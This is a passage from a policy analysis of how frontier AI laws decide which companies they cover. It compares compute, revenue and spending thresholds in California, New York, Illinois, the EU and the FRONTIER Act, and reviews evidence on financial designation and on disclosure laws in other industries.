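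The insurer AIG was the obvious reason for this power. State regulators supervised its insurance subsidiaries, but many of its worst losses in 2008 came from a separate unit that had sold protection against defaults on mortgage-related debt. Others came from a program that lent out the insurers' securities. Nobody was effectively supervising the whole company, and the government had to rescue it. This is good evidence for Ball and Ramakrishnan's view that a regulator can miss a serious risk by examining each part of a company separately.

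The Council designated AIG and GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric, in July 2013. It added the insurers Prudential in September 2013 and MetLife in December 2014. By October 2018 all four were free of the designation:

- **MetLife sued.** In March 2016 a federal district judge, Rosemary Collyer, threw out its designation. The Council's own guidance had promised an assessment of how likely a company was to get into distress, but the Council did not make one. It also failed to support its predictions of harm and refused to consider what the designation would cost MetLife. The government appealed but dropped the case in 2018.
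- **GE Capital shrank.** General Electric sold most of the business. GE Capital's assets fell from about $549 billion in 2012 to $265 billion in early 2016, and it cut its short-term borrowing sharply. The Council lifted the designation that June.
- **AIG and Prudential persuaded the Council.** AIG had become much smaller by the time of its release in 2017. Prudential had grown, but in 2018 the Council concluded that its distress would not threaten the financial system.

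GE Capital's case looks like a success for regulation, because the company gave up what had made it dangerous. But General Electric also had commercial reasons to sell, so the designation was not the only cause.

The MetLife case shows that an agency that has to explain why a particular company is dangerous can lose in court if its reasoning is weak. An agency that picked AI companies by judgment would face the same risk, with much thinner evidence than exists about insurers. A legislature can avoid this dispute by setting a numerical threshold in the statute, because the agency then has to prove only that a company exceeds it.

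How a discretionary power is used also depends heavily on who holds it. In 2019 the Council decided to look first at risky activities across the industry and to designate companies only as a last resort. It reversed this policy in 2023 and proposed returning to it in March 2026, as Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026) recounts. Under FSOC's *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), the Council would designate a company only if regulating activities could not deal with the risk or was not doing so. The proposal also includes a cost-benefit analysis and an assessment of how likely the company is to get into distress, both of which Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) trace to the 2019 guidance and the MetLife ruling. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2026), an "off-ramp" would also give a company or its regulators time to fix a problem before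 any designation.

Jonathan Gould, who heads the agency that supervises national banks, supports the proposal. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* reports that he worked on MetLife's challenge as a private lawyer. The Council has not used this power, one of the most ambitious company-based powers in American finance, since it designated MetLife over a decade ago.

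### Gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act

The European Union's Digital Markets Act of 2022 combines a numerical threshold with judgment. It regulates "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms other businesses depend on to reach customers. It applies to listed types of service, such as search engines, app stores and social networks. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets three conditions:

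- It had at least €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one. It must also offer the same service in at least three member states.
- The service had at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last year.
- The service reached those user figures in each of the last three years.

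A company that meets the conditions must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body. It can then try to rebut the presumption by showing that, exceptionally, its service is not an important gateway or does not have a lasting position. After a market investigation, the Commission can also designate a company below the thresholds. The law prohibits companies from splitting up services to stay below them.

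In September 2023 the Commission named Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft as the first gatekeepers, covering 22 services. Companies have used the right to rebut with mixed success. Gmail and Outlook.com met the user thresholds, but the Commission accepted that they were not gateways. It later left out Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing too. ByteDance argued that TikTok was a challenger to established platforms, but lost in the EU's General Court in July 2024. The Commission also used its discretion to add Apple's iPad operating system, which had slightly too few end users to meet the threshold.

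Under this design, the company has to explain why it should not be covered, which reverses the burden that defeated the Council in the MetLife case. The design would be harder to use for AI. The Digital Markets Act addresses market power, and having many users is a large part of that problem. Spending on AI research is only a proxy for danger, so a regulator judging a rebuttal would have to decide whether the developer's systems were dangerous, which is the question the proxy is meant to avoid.

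### The debate among financial regulators

Financial regulators have argued for years about whether to regulate entities or activities. Banks often favor the principle of "same activity, same risk, same regulation" because they compete with technology companies that face fewer rules. *Implementing the principle of "same activity, same risk, same regulation"*, from the research arm of the Spanish bank BBVA, calls the principle key to a level playing field.

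Fernando Restoy disagreed in *Fintech regulation* (2021), which he wrote at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks. He argued that regulators could not make the rules much more uniform without sacrificing more important goals, and that large technology companies needed more entity-based rules. He called the entity-based approach "indispensable" for financial stability, in a passage that Skinner (2021) reproduces, and said that competition and operational resilience (the ability to keep services running) need both kinds of rule.

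Three of Restoy's BIS colleagues, Borio, Claessens and Tarashev, thought much of the debate was confused. Their paper *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation* (2022) classifies a rule by what it constrains. An activity-based rule constrains one activity regardless of what else the company does. A limit on the size of a mortgage relative to the borrower's income is an example, even if the law applies it only to banks. An entity-based rule constrains a combination of activities within one company. A minimum capital requirement is the standard example because it relates how a bank funds itself to the loans it makes.

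Borio and colleagues recommend activity-based rules when the activity itself causes the problem and regulators can control it in isolation. Entity-based rules work better when a whole company could fail and disrupt important services. This risk is common in finance because a bank's main weakness comes from combining long-term loans with deposits that customers can withdraw at any time. Regulators can also use both types of rules. For technology companies that offer financial services, Borio and colleagues think activity-based rules are a natural start but will generally be insufficient.

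Their definition also helps to sort the duties in AI laws into activity-based and entity-based rules. California requires certain companies to publish a report on each new model, which is close to an activity-based rule even though other companies are exempt. It also requires them to explain their internal governance, which is an entity-based rule. A rule that suppliers of synthetic DNA must screen their orders is activity-based, and makes sense because the dangerous step is the same whoever takes it. An entity-based rule fits better for the risk that a developer will lose control of an unreleased model, because that risk depends on the developer's security, its staff and how it uses its other models.

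Each approach also leaves a gap, which the IMF (2014) illustrates with a grid of companies and activities. An activity can move to another type of company if the law covers only one type, and companies can switch to a different activity if the law covers only one activity.

American mortgages are a large example of the first problem. Bowman told Congress that banks' share of mortgage originations fell from about 60% in 2008 to around 35% in 2023, and described part of the growth in non-bank lending as a shift away from regulated banks. This evidence supports her push to ease capital rules on banks' mortgage business, but the change is large. In AI, the equivalent would be risky development moving to companies below the threshold. A disclosure duty is too light a burden to cause much of that, but stricter duties might.

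### Drug approval

Drug law is the usual example of regulating the product. In the United States, a company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for each new drug. It has to show, normally through clinical trials, that the drug is safe and effective for a stated use. Small companies and companies with good records need this approval too.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think this suits drugs partly because developing them is slow and the process changes little from year to year. Their contrast between drugs and banks is useful but a little too sharp, because even product regulation needs some continuing oversight of the company. The FDA inspects factories and requires companies to report side effects after approval. In 2020 it asked companies to withdraw the heartburn drug ranitidine, sold as Zantac, after finding that a probable carcinogen could build up in it during storage.

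A developer that runs a model on its own servers can monitor users, change the safeguards or switch the model off, so its conduct still matters after release. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so checks before release matter much more, as they do for drugs. But people can modify a downloaded model or connect it to new tools, so regulators learn less about later risk from a check before release than from a drug trial.

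### How far the comparison with banks goes

The comparison is most convincing for developers whose systems are in constant use. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a model that hundreds of millions of people and businesses rely on and that handles billions of dollars of commerce a day. An attack on it could disrupt many parts of the economy at once, even if the model could not cause a catastrophe by itself. Problems can also spread inside the company if a developer uses a badly behaved model to build its next models or to watch for security breaches, because the fault may affect everything that follows.

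The comparison with banking is much weaker evidence of what a law can achieve, because banking law has several advantages that AI law lacks. The clearest is capital, which regulators can measure, compare across banks and set a minimum for. Capital also absorbs losses whatever their cause, so regulators do not have to predict the particular mistake. Frontier developers have no equivalent. A financial reserve could compensate some victims, but it would not stop a weapon or recover a stolen model.

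Banks also have an experienced supervisor, whose examiners see confidential records, rate each bank and can order changes. The American rating system has changed little since 1979, according to Bowman, and regulators are now trying to replace its subjective judgments of management with measurable factors. Supervisors of AI companies would have few such factors. New York's Department of Financial Services, which will make rules under the RAISE Act, already supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience examining companies but not AI models.

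Even experienced supervisors can focus on the wrong things. Bowman told Congress that a Fed review of its outstanding demands on banks found that many concerned procedures or paperwork rather than threats to a bank's safety. She favors lighter supervision, but the finding is consistent with what happened at Silicon Valley Bank, where a long list of criticisms did not lead to action in time. AI regulators would be at greater risk of this mistake because a missing document is much easier to identify than an unsafe model.

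Banks also differ from AI developers in that the government insures their deposits up to a limit. This gives the government a financial stake in each bank and a strong justification for inspecting it. Banks accept close supervision partly because they could hardly attract ordinary depositors without the insurance. AI developers receive no comparable benefit in exchange for supervision, so a government would have to justify intrusive powers by the danger to the public alone.

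Banking is therefore a much better precedent for covering whole companies than for a law limited to disclosure. In recent decades, large banks have faced capital rules, examinations and stress tests as well as disclosure requirements, and some have still failed.

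## Setting the threshold that decides which companies are covered

A legislature that writes a number into its statute avoids the kind of dispute MetLife won against the Financial Stability Oversight Council, but it still has to decide what to count and how high to set the number. American legislators have largely settled on 10^26 operations of training compute as the threshold for coverage under a frontier AI law. They agree less on how to identify the biggest developers, and have tried revenue, spending and a combination of the two.

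### The main triggers

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) sets the state's threshold. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE Act, copies it almost word for word. So does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the engrossed text of SB 315, except for one difference in wording that matters for companies that fine-tune models. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that the law Illinois enacted is very similar to the other two.

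The main federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act*, H.R. 9925. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, 2026. The bill would create three tiers, each with all the duties of the tiers below it (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

| Law or proposal | Basic trigger | Trigger for heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
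| SB 53, amended RAISE Act, SB 315 | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Also more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including affiliates |
| EU AI Act | Offering a general-purpose model on the EU market | A model trained with more than 10^25 operations, or one that the regulator designates |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | Spending more than $1 billion in a year on broadly capable AI | None |
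| FRONTIER Act | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations | *Large:* also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. *Very large:* more than $5 billion and at least $10 billion |

California's law uses a hybrid threshold, in which a company's revenue matters only once it has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A bank with $100 billion in revenue and no frontier model is not covered. A frontier developer with little revenue has only basic duties, such as short transparency reports and incident reports, and does not need a safety framework.

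Compute is therefore a proxy for danger, while revenue mainly shows which companies can afford the heavier duties. The Act describes large frontier developers as "well-resourced". The revenue test also determines which developers risk a fine, because the main civil penalties in all three states apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that hides a critical safety incident breaks the law, but the attorney general cannot use those penalties against it.

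New York's version has two extra limits. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited New York universities.

### From $100 million to $500 million

In the last weeks of the 2025 session, California legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The same amendments created the two tiers and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold.

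The change made no difference to the leading companies, whose revenue is far above either figure. But a frontier developer with $300 million in revenue would no longer need a safety framework. The cost of compliance is a weak reason for this exemption, because a company that can pay to build a leading model can also pay a few people to write down how it manages the risks. The higher threshold makes more sense for the future, when cheaper computing may let much smaller firms afford 10^26 operations.

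New York's original RAISE Act used a different test. According to JD Supra, it defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models. It also covered distilled models, which are trained on a larger model's output to gain similar capabilities, if the compute cost more than $5 million. The 2026 amendments replaced the spending test with California's revenue test and dropped the separate rule for distilled models. This gave companies a single standard across the two states, but revenue is a less direct measure of investment in AI than compute spending.

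The FRONTIER Act would bring back a spending test with a fairly low threshold, $1 billion over 36 months. That averages about $333 million a year, a third of Ball and Ramakrishnan's figure. The bill's revenue requirement for large developers averages less than $17 million a year. A startup that trains a frontier model, earns $100 million a year and spends $500 million a year on AI would be a large developer under the bill but not in California. A conglomerate that trained one frontier model for $400 million and then stopped would be a large developer in California but not under the bill.

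The bill's spending test counts money spent on developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, whether the company records it as an immediate expense or spreads it over several years, so a developer cannot lower its total by changing its accounting method. The bill does not settle how to divide the cost of chips used both for this work and for serving customers.

The bill's timing is also better than California's because it tests a company on the first day of every month, using the previous 36 months. A fast-growing developer could therefore count as large before the calendar year ends.

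### Estimating training compute

The usual rule of thumb for a language model is:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

A model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, just above the American threshold. A model with a tenth of the parameters and the same data takes about 1.2 × 10^25, which is far below the American threshold but above the European one.

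Many recent models use only some of their parameters to process each token, and the formula counts only those active parameters. A trillion-parameter model that uses a tenth of its parameters for each token needs only about 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train on the same data. Using the total parameter count would overstate that figure tenfold and can give the wrong answer about whether the law applies.

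Someone who knows the hardware can check the estimate by multiplying the number of chips, the useful operations each performs per second and the length of the training run. For example, 20,000 chips that each average 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second would take about 145 days to reach 10^26 operations. The statutory threshold is based on this total. CSIS and Ball and Ramakrishnan both describe FLOPs as operations per second, but that measures speed.

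The formula covers the main training run, but the American laws also count later refinement by the developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that refinement once took about 1% of total compute, but that by 2025 observers put it at 10% to 20%. If the main run took 8.5 × 10^25 operations and refinement accounts for 10% of the total, the total is about 9.4 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. If refinement accounts for 20%, the total is about 1.06 × 10^26, and the developer is covered.

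### Which models are above the threshold

A developer can make this calculation from its own records, but outsiders usually cannot, because companies often keep the number of parameters, the amount of data and the details of later training secret. California does not require developers to include any of these figures, or the total compute, in their transparency reports.

Researchers have to infer from other evidence which models exceed a compute threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, maintains a list of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. To find ones from lesser-known developers, it looked for models whose benchmark scores were at least as high as the lowest score among three models it knew to be above that level: the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra. It checked separate leaderboards for Chinese models.

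Guessing compute from capability is a sensible way to find candidates, but it is an awkward basis for enforcing a compute threshold. It reverses the reasoning of legislators, who use compute because it is supposed to indicate capability. A small, efficient model with excellent scores could appear to have crossed the threshold when it had not, so a prosecutor would need the company's records.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected that 10 notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Even a good estimate of a particular model's compute may not be enough to determine its legal status. If an outsider's best guess is 1.2 × 10^26 and could be wrong by a factor of two either way, the true figure lies between 6 × 10^25 and 2.4 × 10^26, so the model could be above or below a 10^26 threshold.

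If a California company publishes no safety framework, outsiders often cannot tell whether it is below a threshold or breaking the law. This secrecy weakens a law that depends on public scrutiny. New York and Illinois reduce the problem by requiring large developers to file a disclosure statement and the state to publish a list of those that have filed. The lists will show which companies accept that they are large developers, but not whether a company missing from the list has calculated its compute correctly, or at all.

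A simple remedy would be to require any company that trains a model above, say, a third of the threshold to report its total confidentially to the state. Officials would then know which companies to watch without making a commercial secret public.

### Four invented companies

These four invented companies show how the triggers differ. All of them do business in the three states and in the EU.

- **Alder** is a large lab. It trained its best model with 5 × 10^26 operations, earns $20 billion a year and spends $15 billion a year on AI.
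- **Birch** is a research lab with no products and no revenue. It has spent $2 billion a year on AI for three years and trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations.
- **Cedar** publishes open-weight models. It trained its largest with 5 × 10^25 operations, earns $30 million a year and spends $100 million a year on AI.
- **Dunmore** is a retailer with $50 billion in yearly revenue. It downloaded another company's model, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and fine-tuned it for customer service with another 10^23. It spends $50 million a year on AI.

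| Trigger | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Dunmore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | Large developer | Basic duties only | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| Illinois | Large developer | Basic duties only | Not covered | Probably not covered, but less clear |
| EU, 10^25 | Covered | Covered if it offers the model | Covered | Probably not covered as a developer |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
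| FRONTIER Act | Very large developer | Basic duties only | Not covered | Probably not covered |

Every trigger catches Alder, so the choice between them matters mainly for the other three.

#### Birch and the revenue test

Birch is the most troubling case. It is at the frontier and spends enough to stay there, but California does not require it to have a safety framework because it sells nothing. It does not have to publish a transparency report either, unless it makes the model available to someone else. It must still report critical safety incidents, and it may not retaliate against staff who report serious dangers. But the public would learn almost nothing about how it manages a model it uses only internally.

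This is an odd result for a law that treats internal use as a source of catastrophic risk. The legislature wrote in its findings that it wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier", but that description fits Birch poorly. New York's original spending test would have made Birch a large developer if it had spent more than $100 million on compute for training frontier models.

The FRONTIER Act measures spending but does not solve the problem, because it also requires more than $50 million in revenue. Birch has spent $6 billion over 36 months, six times the spending threshold for a large developer. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the higher tiers as based on AI development spending. The revenue condition therefore seems to serve little purpose in a case like this, since a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI does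 not need protection as a struggling startup.

Birch might end up in the large tier by accident because the bill does not define gross revenue. A lab that keeps $2 billion of its investors' money in the bank at 4% interest earns $80 million a year. If that interest counts as revenue, Birch is a large developer. Congress could remove the uncertainty by dropping the revenue condition from the large tier.

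Without its big model, Birch would fall outside the American laws, however much it spent. Only Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal would still cover it. That could matter if Birch were developing a way to get dangerous capabilities from much less training compute.

#### Cedar and the lower European threshold

Cedar's model used half the compute that triggers the American laws and five times the amount that triggers the EU's heavier duties. Cedar's small budget also keeps it outside Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal. Whether leaving it out is a gap depends on what the model can do. If it is an ordinary model a year or two behind the frontier, a safety framework would probably add little. But if it can help people make weapons, the consequences could be worse than with a closed model, because nobody can recall released weights.

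California's legislators acknowledged this risk in the Act. They wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose significant catastrophic risks in the future, and that the state might then need more legislation. But under this approach, the state has to discover the danger before the company has any duty to look for it.

#### Dunmore and fine-tuning

California's rule on fine-tuning depends on two definitions. The definition of a frontier *model* adds the original training run to any later fine-tuning, so Dunmore's customized model counts as 2.001 × 10^26 operations and is a frontier model. But the definition of a frontier *developer* is based on how much computing power "the person has used, or intends to use". Dunmore used 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the threshold, so on the most natural reading it is not a frontier developer, however large its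 revenue. New York's law uses the same wording.

The engrossed Illinois text leaves out the phrase about what the person has used. It covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" in the definition of a frontier model, and those specifications count compute from the original training run. The FRONTIER Act has similar wording. A lawyer could argue that Dunmore trained a frontier model and that the model's total compute meets the specifications.

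That argument would probably fail, since another company performed more than 99.9% of the operations. But if it succeeded, Dunmore's revenue would immediately make it a *large* developer in Illinois, and it would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would have only the basic duties, because it has spent just $150 million on AI in three years. The spending test would spare it heavier duties that have little to do with its business.

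The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines generally treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For this model the threshold would be about 6.7 × 10^25 operations, and Dunmore used far less. American regulators could adopt a similar rule, although a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards.

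An exemption that sensibly leaves a retailer with a customer-service chatbot out of a frontier AI law also covers someone who downloads an open-weight frontier model, removes its safeguards and releases the result. Under California's definitions, that person does not have to report to the state on the modified model. On the most natural reading, the original developer doesn't have to either, because it did not make or deploy the new version.

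### Affiliates and control

The three states add the revenue of a developer's affiliates to its own. An affiliate is a person or company that controls the developer, is under its control, or shares a controller with it. If Dunmore bought Birch, Birch would become a large developer once the state counted Dunmore's revenue, even though Birch still earned nothing.

Investors are a harder case. The law firm Steptoe reads California's term as potentially including major investors. That may be right, but size alone should not be enough, because the definition depends on control. An investor with 60% of the votes clearly controls a company, and one with 3% and no special rights does not. The answer is less clear for an investor with 30%, two board seats and a veto over the budget, because California's Act does not define control.

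Birch's duties could therefore depend on a private contract with its investors. New York and Illinois make this somewhat easier to check by requiring privately held large developers to list everyone who owns at least 5% of the company in their disclosure statements. But only large developers have to file, so the state would receive the list after Birch had accepted that it was large, when it would be less useful.

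California's affiliate rule applies only to revenue, which also leaves a gap in how the law treats compute. Suppose Birch creates two subsidiaries. One uses 7 × 10^25 operations to train a model, and the other uses 5 × 10^25 to refine it. The finished model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which makes it a frontier model, but neither subsidiary used more than 10^26.

New York and Illinois largely prevent this trick by defining a "person" to include a group of people or companies acting in concert. California's Act does not define the term, so the attorney general would have to persuade a court to treat the subsidiaries as one developer. A court might well agree, but legislators could settle the matter by adding a one-sentence definition.

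The FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate has a different flaw. It covers only control through an intermediary, whereas the state laws cover both direct and indirect control. Read literally, the bill would count the revenue and spending of a company that owns a developer through a holding company, but not those of a company that owns it directly. This looks like a drafting mistake, since Congress would have little reason to want that distinction.

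### Keeping the thresholds current

A fixed compute threshold can become too low or too high over time. As computing gets cheaper, a growing number of ordinary models cross the threshold, so Epoch AI concludes that a compute-based law would have to either cope with many qualifying models or raise its threshold over time. But better training methods also let developers get the same capabilities from less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

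California's legislature has become less willing to let officials make this adjustment. SB 1047 would have let its Board of Frontier Models update the law's scope by regulation, and earlier versions of SB 53 gave a similar power to the attorney general. The September 2025 amendments removed that power. Under the final Act, the state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but any change requires the legislature to pass a new law.

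There is a reasonable case for leaving the decision to elected legislators, since moving a threshold can impose duties on companies that had none. But a yearly recommendation is useful only if the legislature acts on it. Companies that would come under a lower threshold will have a strong reason to oppose it, and the people it protects may not know the review is happening.

The Act gives the department some good criteria. It has to consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, how complicated the test is and whether outsiders can verify the result. No single trigger does well on all of these:

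- **Compute** gives a developer an early answer, because it plans a training run in advance. The counting rules are complicated, though, and outsiders can rarely check the total.
- **Revenue** is simple and usually easy to verify for a listed company. It says little about the danger of a model, and a developer cannot always predict it.
- **Spending** is a better guide to a company's ambitions in AI. Outsiders would need detailed accounts to check it.
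- **Capability** is closest to what legislators care about. A developer may not know the answer until it has trained and tested the model.

The other states also rely mainly on advice. New York's new frontier AI office, part of the Department of Financial Services, must include any recommended changes in its yearly reports from 2028, and the Illinois emergency management agency must do the same from 2029. The New York office probably cannot use its rulemaking power to replace a number set by statute, but it could explain how to count synthetic data or failed training runs, which would remove some of the uncertainty around the threshold.

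The FRONTIER Act would give more power to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them by regulation but not lower them. The under secretary would have to aim for levels that cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, while considering improvements in algorithms and hardware. If those improvements made smaller models dangerous, the evidence would support a lower threshold, but the under secretary could not set one. This makes the bill predictable for small companies, but it also makes its coverage easier to shrink than to expand.

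A threshold could also adjust automatically. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* defines a frontier model as one that ranked in the top 10 by training compute when it was released, so the threshold rises as developers train larger models. This definition works well for research, but as a legal test it would make a company's duties depend on its rivals' secret training runs, and the company might not know whether it was covered until after the release. It would also identify ten frontier models regardless of how many models were dangerous.

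California could still move toward a definition based on capability. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that the Department of Technology may recommend criteria beyond compute and revenue, including what a model can do. Bommasani and colleagues had advised letting policymakers change the metrics as well as the threshold values. A law might, for instance, cover any developer whose model exceeded a set score on tests of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. But any trigger based on dangerous properties would give companies outside the law a reason not to test for them.

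The EU uses capability to supplement compute. Bommasani and colleagues, quoted by the committee, explain that 10^25 operations is the default test, but the regulator can also consider benchmark results, parameter count, dataset size, training cost and the number of users. One possible sign of wide reach is 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert the regulator to a risky model that the numerical thresholds miss.

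This is probably the best use for a capability test. Most developers would know from their compute whether the law applied, and the state could still designate a company like Cedar if independent testing showed that its model was dangerous. But the state would have to defend each designation with evidence, and a company could challenge its designation in court, as MetLife did.

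## What disclosure laws in other industries have achieved

Requiring companies above a threshold to disclose information may not change what they do. Governments have required disclosure from polluters, restaurants, hospitals, banks and listed companies, and the effects researchers have measured are mixed. Two of the most famous successes look weaker now than they did when other governments began to copy them.

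### From publication to conduct

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) calls the steps between a disclosure and a change in conduct an "action cycle". A company publishes information it might have preferred to keep private. Someone receives it, understands it and makes a different choice, such as eating at another restaurant. The company notices, works out why and improves. The cycle can break at any step, and even a completed cycle can fail to do any good. For example, a shopper who reads nutrition labels might switch to cookies with less sugar but more saturated fat.

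People mostly use disclosed information that fits the way they already make decisions. It has to matter to them, be available when and where they make the decision, and be easy to understand. For a disclosure to change a company's behavior, the company has to care how people react and be able to tell what caused the reaction. Some companies improve in advance because they expect a reaction, so a disclosure can work even if few people read it.

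Fung and colleagues reviewed the research on eight American disclosure policies. They rated three as highly effective: corporate financial reporting, restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles County, and data on who receives mortgages. Nutrition labels, toxic pollution reports, and information about hazardous chemicals at work were moderately effective. Hospital safety reports and advance notice of factory closures were ineffective, though the evidence on hospitals was divided.

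Employers must give 60 days' notice of a large closure, but by then they have already made the decision. Similarly, a transparency report published with a new AI model comes after the developer has decided to release it. Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery, but in one survey 87% of cardiologists said the reports had little or no influence on their referrals. More than half of the surgeons surveyed said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients, whose deaths could have hurt their ratings. An AI developer that has to publish its test results could similarly choose easier tests.

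### The Toxics Release Inventory

Since 1987, American manufacturing plants that handle more than a set amount of a listed chemical have had to report how much of it they release each year. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. The law does not limit releases, but reported releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994, according to *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (Bui, 2005). Kraft (2014) puts the decline for the original 286 core chemicals at over 60% by 2011.

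The dispute is about the cause. Nobody tracked these releases before 1987, so researchers cannot compare plants before and after the law. Bui instead studied petroleum refineries, linking their reports to census data on each plant's inputs, output and spending on pollution control. The refineries had become substantially cleaner, and not by switching to unlisted chemicals. But their toxic releases fell as they spent more on controlling ordinary air pollutants, which conventional regulation already limited. Much of the improvement was therefore a by-product of that regulation.

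Earlier studies had found that heavy polluters' share prices fell when the EPA published data on their toxic releases, which suggested that investors were punishing them. Bui noticed that these studies had not accounted for all the companies' figures coming out on the same day, when their share prices could have moved together for an unrelated reason. After correcting for this, Bui found no significant effect on oil companies' share prices. Refineries did release less, relative to their output, in states that had set their own targets for toxic chemicals. Bui concluded that disclosure probably worked mainly by giving state and local governments the data to regulate more strictly.

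Some of the reported decline may not have happened. Plants estimate their own releases, and the EPA's quality surveys covered only about 50 of them. According to Fung and colleagues, some companies achieved "paper reductions" by changing how they made the estimates. Reporting thresholds can also make releases appear to fall. A plant that cuts its processing of a chemical from 26,000 pounds a year to 24,000 falls below the usual 25,000-pound threshold, so its releases no longer appear in the data. *What do we really know* (Bennear, 2008) estimated that such non-reporting could account for up to 40% of the observed decline in Massachusetts.

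In a separate presentation, Bennear (2008) compared chemicals that plants had just begun to report with those the same plants already reported. If publicity drove the reductions, one might expect the newly reported chemicals to fall faster, but the evidence that they did was limited. This is a weak test because publicity could have been reducing both groups.

Readers can also draw opposite conclusions from the same figures. In August 2025 the EPA announced the data for 2023 under the headline *New Data Shows Chemical Releases Decline While American Economy Thrives* (2025). Borst (2025), a reporter for E&E News, pointed out that releases had risen by about 2% since 2022 and 10% since 2021, though they remained well below their level a decade earlier. The weight of a release is a poor measure of its danger, since a small release of one chemical can do more harm than a large release of another.

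The inventory probably reduced pollution, but by less than the reported totals fell. Part of the effect may have come from inside the companies, because many plants had to add up their releases for the first time and chief executives had to sign the reports. Some executives told researchers that this made them pay attention to the total. A duty to assess catastrophic risk could have a similar effect on an AI developer that has never done so properly, but it would do less at companies that already write such assessments.

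### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In January 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a letter grade, usually A, B or C, to display at the entrance after a health inspection. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores had risen and customers had responded to the grades. They also found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness had fallen by about 20%.

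To reach that last figure, they compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, and food-borne illness with other digestive disorders. In simplified form:

**effect of grades = (change in food-borne admissions in Los Angeles − change in the rest of California) − (the same difference for other digestive admissions)**

Subtracting the other digestive admissions controls for anything that affected hospital admissions in Los Angeles generally, such as a change in how hospitals admitted patients, but not for a regional change in food-borne illness.

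*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended Jin and Leslie's hospital data from five years to 26 and added laboratory-confirmed illnesses. It found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had struck the south of the state shortly before Los Angeles began grading restaurants. Jin and Leslie's data started in 1995, so it included the decline after the outbreak but not the rise before it. In 1998 the salmonella rate fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighboring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants.

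Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test, applying the original method to the other Southern California counties as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. The method produced an "effect" about as large as the one in Los Angeles. When they used Southern California as the comparison group and a less restrictive model, the effect of the real grades disappeared.

In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion. They confirmed that admissions had fallen markedly in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but found no significant difference from the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighboring counties too. That is possible, but it would be strange if a spillover helped Orange County more than the grades helped Los Angeles, and the outbreak is a simpler explanation. The 20% figure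 should no longer count as good evidence.

By then, nearly 30 jurisdictions had adopted restaurant grades since the original paper, and the illness finding had come up in 61% of the policy debates that Ho and colleagues identified. That finding was also a main reason for the high rating in *Full Disclosure*.

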